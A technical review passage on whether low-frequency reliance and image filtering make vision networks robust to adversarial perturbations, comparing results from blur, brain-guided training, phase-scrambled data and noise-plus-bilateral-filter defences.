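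These methods reduced the accuracy of the defence by Guo, Rana and colleagues to 0% on ImageNet, with a typical change of about 1.3/255 per colour value. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training did not rely on such gradients, and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

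Blur has a smooth gradient, so attacking it doesn't require this trick. More fundamentally, a filter has to let some frequencies through for the network to recognise anything, and, as in the linear model, an informed attacker can put the whole perturbation in those frequencies. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, call this a cat-and-mouse game, since attackers can respond to each fixed filter with a perturbation designed to pass through it.

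Lao and colleagues instead average a network's internal features over slightly shifted copies of the image. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under 100 steps of PGD from 46.4% to 55.2%. When the attacker could compute gradients through every shifted copy, accuracy was 52.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. This is much better than the result with the fixed filters, but Lao and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for this informed attacker.

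Filtering has also returned as a defence for CLIP. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, low-pass filtering alone gave CLIP an average accuracy of 30.8% on general object datasets and 6.9% on scene datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255. The paper's own defence, which reached 66.4% and 34.2% respectively, compares CLIP's features for an image with those for a blurred copy. If they differ too much, it makes a small change to the image that moves its features towards those of the blurred copy and away from the original ones.

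The results suggest that these attacks were not the strongest possible. On a dataset of aircraft, the defended model classified 31.2% of attacked images correctly but only 22.7% of unattacked ones, and it also did better on attacked images in three other datasets. The researchers suggest that a perturbation reveals the direction of the correct class, which the defence then uses. But an attacker who took the defence into account could always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be higher than accuracy on unattacked images.

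### Brain data and networks trained behind a blur

Adding a filter to a trained network leaves its weights unchanged. Training the network with a bias towards low frequencies could work better, because the network can then adapt to the bias.

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, came to this idea through two networks trained partly on brain recordings. The first, a ResNet-18, classified greyscale CIFAR-10 images. An extra term in its loss made its features for two images more alike if neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex (V1) responded to the images similarly. The second, a VGG-19, classified greyscale TinyImageNet images and also learned to predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons.

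The table compares each with an ordinary network of the same design. The first two columns give the average size of the smallest perturbation that made the network choose a given wrong class. The last two give the half-power frequency of those perturbations, converted to cycles per image.

| Brain data | Perturbation, ordinary | Perturbation, with brain data | Half-power frequency, ordinary | Half-power frequency, with brain data |
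|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.34/255 | 3.09/255 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Monkey | 1.93/255 | 2.64/255 | 20.2 | 19.6 |

Using the mouse data more than doubled the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network and clearly shifted the perturbation towards low frequencies. Using the monkey data increased the size needed by 37% with almost no shift in frequency, which is hard to explain if low frequencies are the main source of robustness.

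Li and colleagues also tested the networks on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another. They raised the dividing frequency until the network was equally likely to choose either picture's class. This frequency fell from 8.4 to 5.9 cycles per image with the mouse data and from 13.6 to 12.0 with the monkey data, so the monkey data did cause some shift by this measure.

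The difference between the mice and the monkeys fits the spatial frequencies their neurons prefer. At the image sizes the animals saw, a typical V1 neuron prefers about 2.7 cycles per image in mice and 16.3 in monkeys. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

They then compared 17 networks that classify colour CIFAR-10 images, most of them from a public collection. Perturbations against the robust networks had lower half-power frequencies than those against the ordinary ones, and the lower this frequency, the larger the perturbation an attacker needed. Individual units show a similar pattern. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that units in robust networks have preferred spatial frequencies more like those of monkey V1 neurons than units in non-robust networks do.

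Li and colleagues tested causation by putting a fixed blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network with it in place. Another network received only the 512 strongest principal components of each image, which are mostly low-frequency. Both gained some robustness. The attacks computed gradients through the added layer and used the best result from several methods, so this is better evidence than the early JPEG tests.

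However, each attack had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who would accept any error could use a smaller perturbation, so the perturbation sizes overstate robustness. Li and colleagues describe the two networks as comparable to the other robust ones, but that group included networks trained only to withstand common corruptions, so the comparison does not show that the two networks match adversarially trained ones.

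It is also unclear how much the blur itself determines what the network learns. In an image 32 pixels wide, the blur halves the amplitude of waves with 4 cycles across the image and leaves about 6% of the amplitude of waves with 8. The network could restore both by multiplying them by 2 and 16, and would then be as fragile as before. Training evidently doesn't undo the blur completely, but nothing in the design prevents training from doing so. Li and colleagues also found that as they widened the blur, accuracy on corrupted images eventually fell on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

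### When a low-frequency bias should help

Li and colleagues suggest that relying on low frequencies should make a network more robust, because images vary most at low frequencies and so should lie farther from the class boundary in those directions. A linear example shows when this reasoning holds.

Suppose each class contains some amount of a coarse wave and a fine wave, and the other class contains the same waves with opposite signs. If one class contains c units of the coarse wave and d of the fine wave, and the network gives them weights a and b, the shortest l2 perturbation that changes the answer has length

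(a·c + b·d) / √(a² + b²)

Swapping the weights from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1 raises the coarse wave's share of the gradient's energy from 20% to 80%. The table shows how this affects the perturbation length an attacker needs.

| Coarse and fine content of the class | Length with weights 1 and 2 | Length with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 1 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

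The same shift in frequency reliance can make a network more robust, less robust or neither. The effect depends on how much the classes differ at each frequency, not on how strong that frequency is in the images. If every image had the same strong low-frequency wave, relying on it would not help.

Results from Bernhard and colleagues show a similar dependence on the dataset. They trained networks with a penalty on the difference between the outputs for an image and for its filtered copies:

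loss = ordinary loss + λ₁ · ‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂ · ‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

Here f(x) is the network's output before it becomes probabilities, x_low and x_high are low-pass and high-pass copies of the image, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. With only the low-pass penalty, the best network for SVHN, the house-number dataset, had a robust accuracy of 41% under PGD with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255). Its low-pass copies kept the central 12-by-12 square of the spectrum. With the cut-off at a 20-by-20 square, robust accuracy was 0%. On CIFAR-10 and the ten-class selection from ImageNet, it was 0% at every cut-off.

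One possible reason is that the penalty covers only the fine detail that images already contain. A network can satisfy the penalty and still respond strongly to fine patterns that photographs rarely contain but an attacker can add.

To check whether leftover high frequencies explained the failure on CIFAR-10, Bernhard and colleagues also removed them from the training images. The best of these networks reached only 11%. Low-frequency content in CIFAR-10 is therefore also easy to attack, at least when a network learns it without adversarial training.

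Using both penalties together worked better on photographs, raising robust accuracy to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 36% on the ImageNet selection. For the ImageNet selection, one penalty used frequencies up to 40 cycles and the other used those above 20. A network that has to give the same answer from low or high frequencies is not biased towards low ones, so this gain doesn't support the usual frequency explanation. The researchers checked for misleading gradients, but they report accuracy only under PGD, and AutoAttack might lower these figures.

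The penalties also helped when combined with adversarial training, although not in the way the frequency explanation suggests. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass penalty raised robust accuracy from 55% to 60%, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at 84%. The low-pass penalty also raised robust accuracy to 60%, but it lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 79%. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already makes the network rely more on low frequencies, so the useful addition is at high frequencies.

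### Networks guided by human brain activity

The most direct test of frequency bias as a cause is *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. It uses networks that earlier work had made more robust through "neural guidance", which trains a network to classify images while also matching its last hidden layer to human brain scans. Seven ResNet-18 networks were each trained with scans from a different region of the ventral stream, the series of brain areas involved in recognizing objects. Guidance from later regions gave more robustness. Random signals and scans paired with the wrong images did not give the same benefit.

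Shao, Ren and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD at 4/255 and computed the share of the perturbations' energy in each frequency band. They compared the changes in these shares with the gains in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Frequencies in cycles per image | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
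|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation is almost perfect for the human channel, the band that people mainly use to recognise objects, according to the 2023 masking study. Robustness went with a smaller share at 7 to 14 cycles, so the pattern is not a simple preference for low frequencies. The spectra were similar with other budgets, an l2 attack and the one-step attack.

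These correlations are less independent than they look, because the shares add up to 100%. All the guided networks had a smaller share in the highest band, so their share had to rise in at least one other band. There are also only ten networks, and robustness and frequency reliance could both follow from the choice of brain region.

The researchers therefore changed frequency reliance directly. They took ordinary training images and scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, which destroys the outlines and patterns there but leaves the amplitudes intact. Each new phase is the angle of

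M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)

where φ is the original phase, φᵣ a random one, and M a number between 0 and 1 for that frequency. With M = 1 the phase stays the same, and with M = 0 it is random. With M = 0.5, an original phase of 0° and a random phase of 90° give 45°. This lets the scrambling set in gradually at the edges of a band.

The networks were again ResNet-18s, trained on 50 ImageNet classes with five random seeds for each condition. The scrambled images replaced 30% of the training images to create a weak bias and 50% to create a strong one. All test images were ordinary photographs. The robustness score summarizes accuracy under PGD attacks at seven budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

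| Phases left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with a strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies passed by a 1.5-pixel blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Frequencies passed by blurs of several widths | Similar or slightly higher |
| Either the human channel or below 3.5 cycles, chosen for each image | Lower |
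| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except frequencies below 3.5 cycles | Lower, by a larger amount |

The training did create the human-channel bias, since it moved the perturbation spectra towards the intended bands, but the bias didn't make the networks robust. The two blur conditions matter because Li and colleagues also used a 1.5-pixel blur. In a 224-pixel image, this blur passes half the amplitude at 28 cycles per image, so its benefit might have come from the human channel. The results count against that idea, since the human-channel bias did harm by itself.

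The robustness gains from low frequencies were small at best. The paper reports slight improvements in its results section, but its methods section states that every biased network was about as robust as the baseline or less so. When the researchers filtered the extra training images instead of scrambling their phases, they found no gain in any condition.

### Whether frequency reliance causes robustness

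Shao, Ren and colleagues base their conclusion on the size of the effects. If low-frequency reliance were the main cause of robustness, a larger shift toward low frequencies should bring a larger gain in robustness. But the guided networks became noticeably more robust after only a small shift, while the networks biased by their training images shifted much further and gained little or nothing. Low-frequency reliance may contribute to robustness, but it seems to be mostly a consequence of whatever guidance changes in the network.

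The spectrum of a perturbation is also a poor guide to robustness, because it doesn't show the gradient's size. Training can shift the gradient towards low frequencies without reducing its size.

A band may also contain both robust and fragile features, and training on scrambled images doesn't teach a network which to use. Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this by comparing how the networks and the brain group 1,000 images. The guided networks grouped them more like the brain than the baseline did, but most of the biased networks did not. The researchers suggest, though their experiments don't test it directly, that guidance works by changing how the network arranges its features, so that images of the same class lie closer together and are easier to separate from other classes.

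Their method changes the training data, which biases the whole network in the same way, whereas neurons in the visual system differ in the frequencies they prefer, even within a small region. A built-in constraint might therefore work better than altered images. Li and colleagues got some robustness from a built-in blur, but Shao, Ren and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients used for learning and for attacks, so the cause of the gain is hard to identify.

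Scrambled images may have side effects too. Outside the intact band, their amplitudes still contain some information about the class, and their random phases add strong noise not found in photographs. Some of the harm from the human-channel bias could come from this noise, although low-frequency networks trained with the same kind of scrambling were not harmed in the same way. The human channel may also lie lower than the band this training targeted, as the later analysis of the same human data suggested.

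The order of the training images also matters. Babies see blurred images before sharp ones, so researchers have tried training networks in the same order. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* (2021), a network that began with blurred images and ended with sharp ones was no better at recognising the blurriest images than one trained only on sharp images. A network trained on a mixture throughout did about 10% better than people on these images. A low-frequency bias from early training can disappear by the end, so researchers testing its effect on robustness have to check that the bias is still there.

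Evidence from a more varied set of networks also makes a single cause unlikely. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ImageNet networks with the same ResNet-50 design but different training. Neither shape bias, reliance on low or high frequencies, nor critical-band measurements were enough to predict how well the networks performed across adversarial attacks, corruptions and unfamiliar kinds of image. The near-perfect correlation among the ten networks in the guidance study may therefore be specific to that way of training.

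### Noise combined with bilateral filters

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. The method adds random noise to each image and then applies an edge-preserving bilateral filter many times, during both training and testing. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46/255, more than five times the usual adversarial budget.

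They argue that the two steps stop different attacks. A filter shrinks a perturbation, but it fails if some misclassified images lie very close to the original. Noise moves the attacked image to a random point nearby, which helps if the misclassified images occupy only a thin region. The argument assumes an ideal filter that leaves every ordinary image unchanged, which no real filter does.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for EfficientNet-B0, a small network. APGD, the adaptive version of PGD, runs for ten steps here. The last column shows accuracy under a 50-step attack that averages each gradient over two random draws of the noise. Both attacks have a budget of about 8/255.

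| Defence | Unperturbed | APGD | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Bilateral filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then 10 filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 10 filters in training and 50 in testing | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| One-step adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

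JPEG and the bilateral filters did almost nothing by themselves, even though the networks had trained with them. The filters helped only in combination with noise, so a loss of fine detail cannot explain the result. Averaging the gradient over just two draws of the noise roughly halved the accuracy of the noise defence. Two draws estimate the average gradient poorly, so more draws might reduce accuracy further.

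On ten ImageNet classes, however, with perturbations of up to about 4/255, bilateral filters raised accuracy under APGD from 10.9% to 27.0%. Noise alone raised it to 38.2%, and the two combined raised it to 37.9%. Filtering can therefore help on larger images, but here it added nothing to the gain from noise.

Stalder and colleagues also combined their method with adversarial training. For a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.6% to 69.6%, or to 67.2% when the attack averaged over the noise. Their largest network reached 74.3% under ordinary AutoAttack, while the best earlier network in their comparison reached 73.7%. With averaging, their network's accuracy was 73.0%, so it beat the earlier result only under an attack that doesn't fully account for the randomness.

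Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for their defence. It leaves out the noise and computes gradients through the filters alone, on the grounds that the noise averages to zero. The adversarially trained networks still did better with the defence than without it, but their large advantage at budgets above 8/255 disappeared. They suggest that this part of the advantage came from misleading gradients.

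The custom attack may be too weak to show how much of the remaining gain is real. It takes only ten steps, and on the ten ImageNet classes it left the undefended network with 16.1% accuracy, compared with 10.9% under APGD. The custom attack was therefore weaker than APGD even on a network with no noise or filter to overcome.
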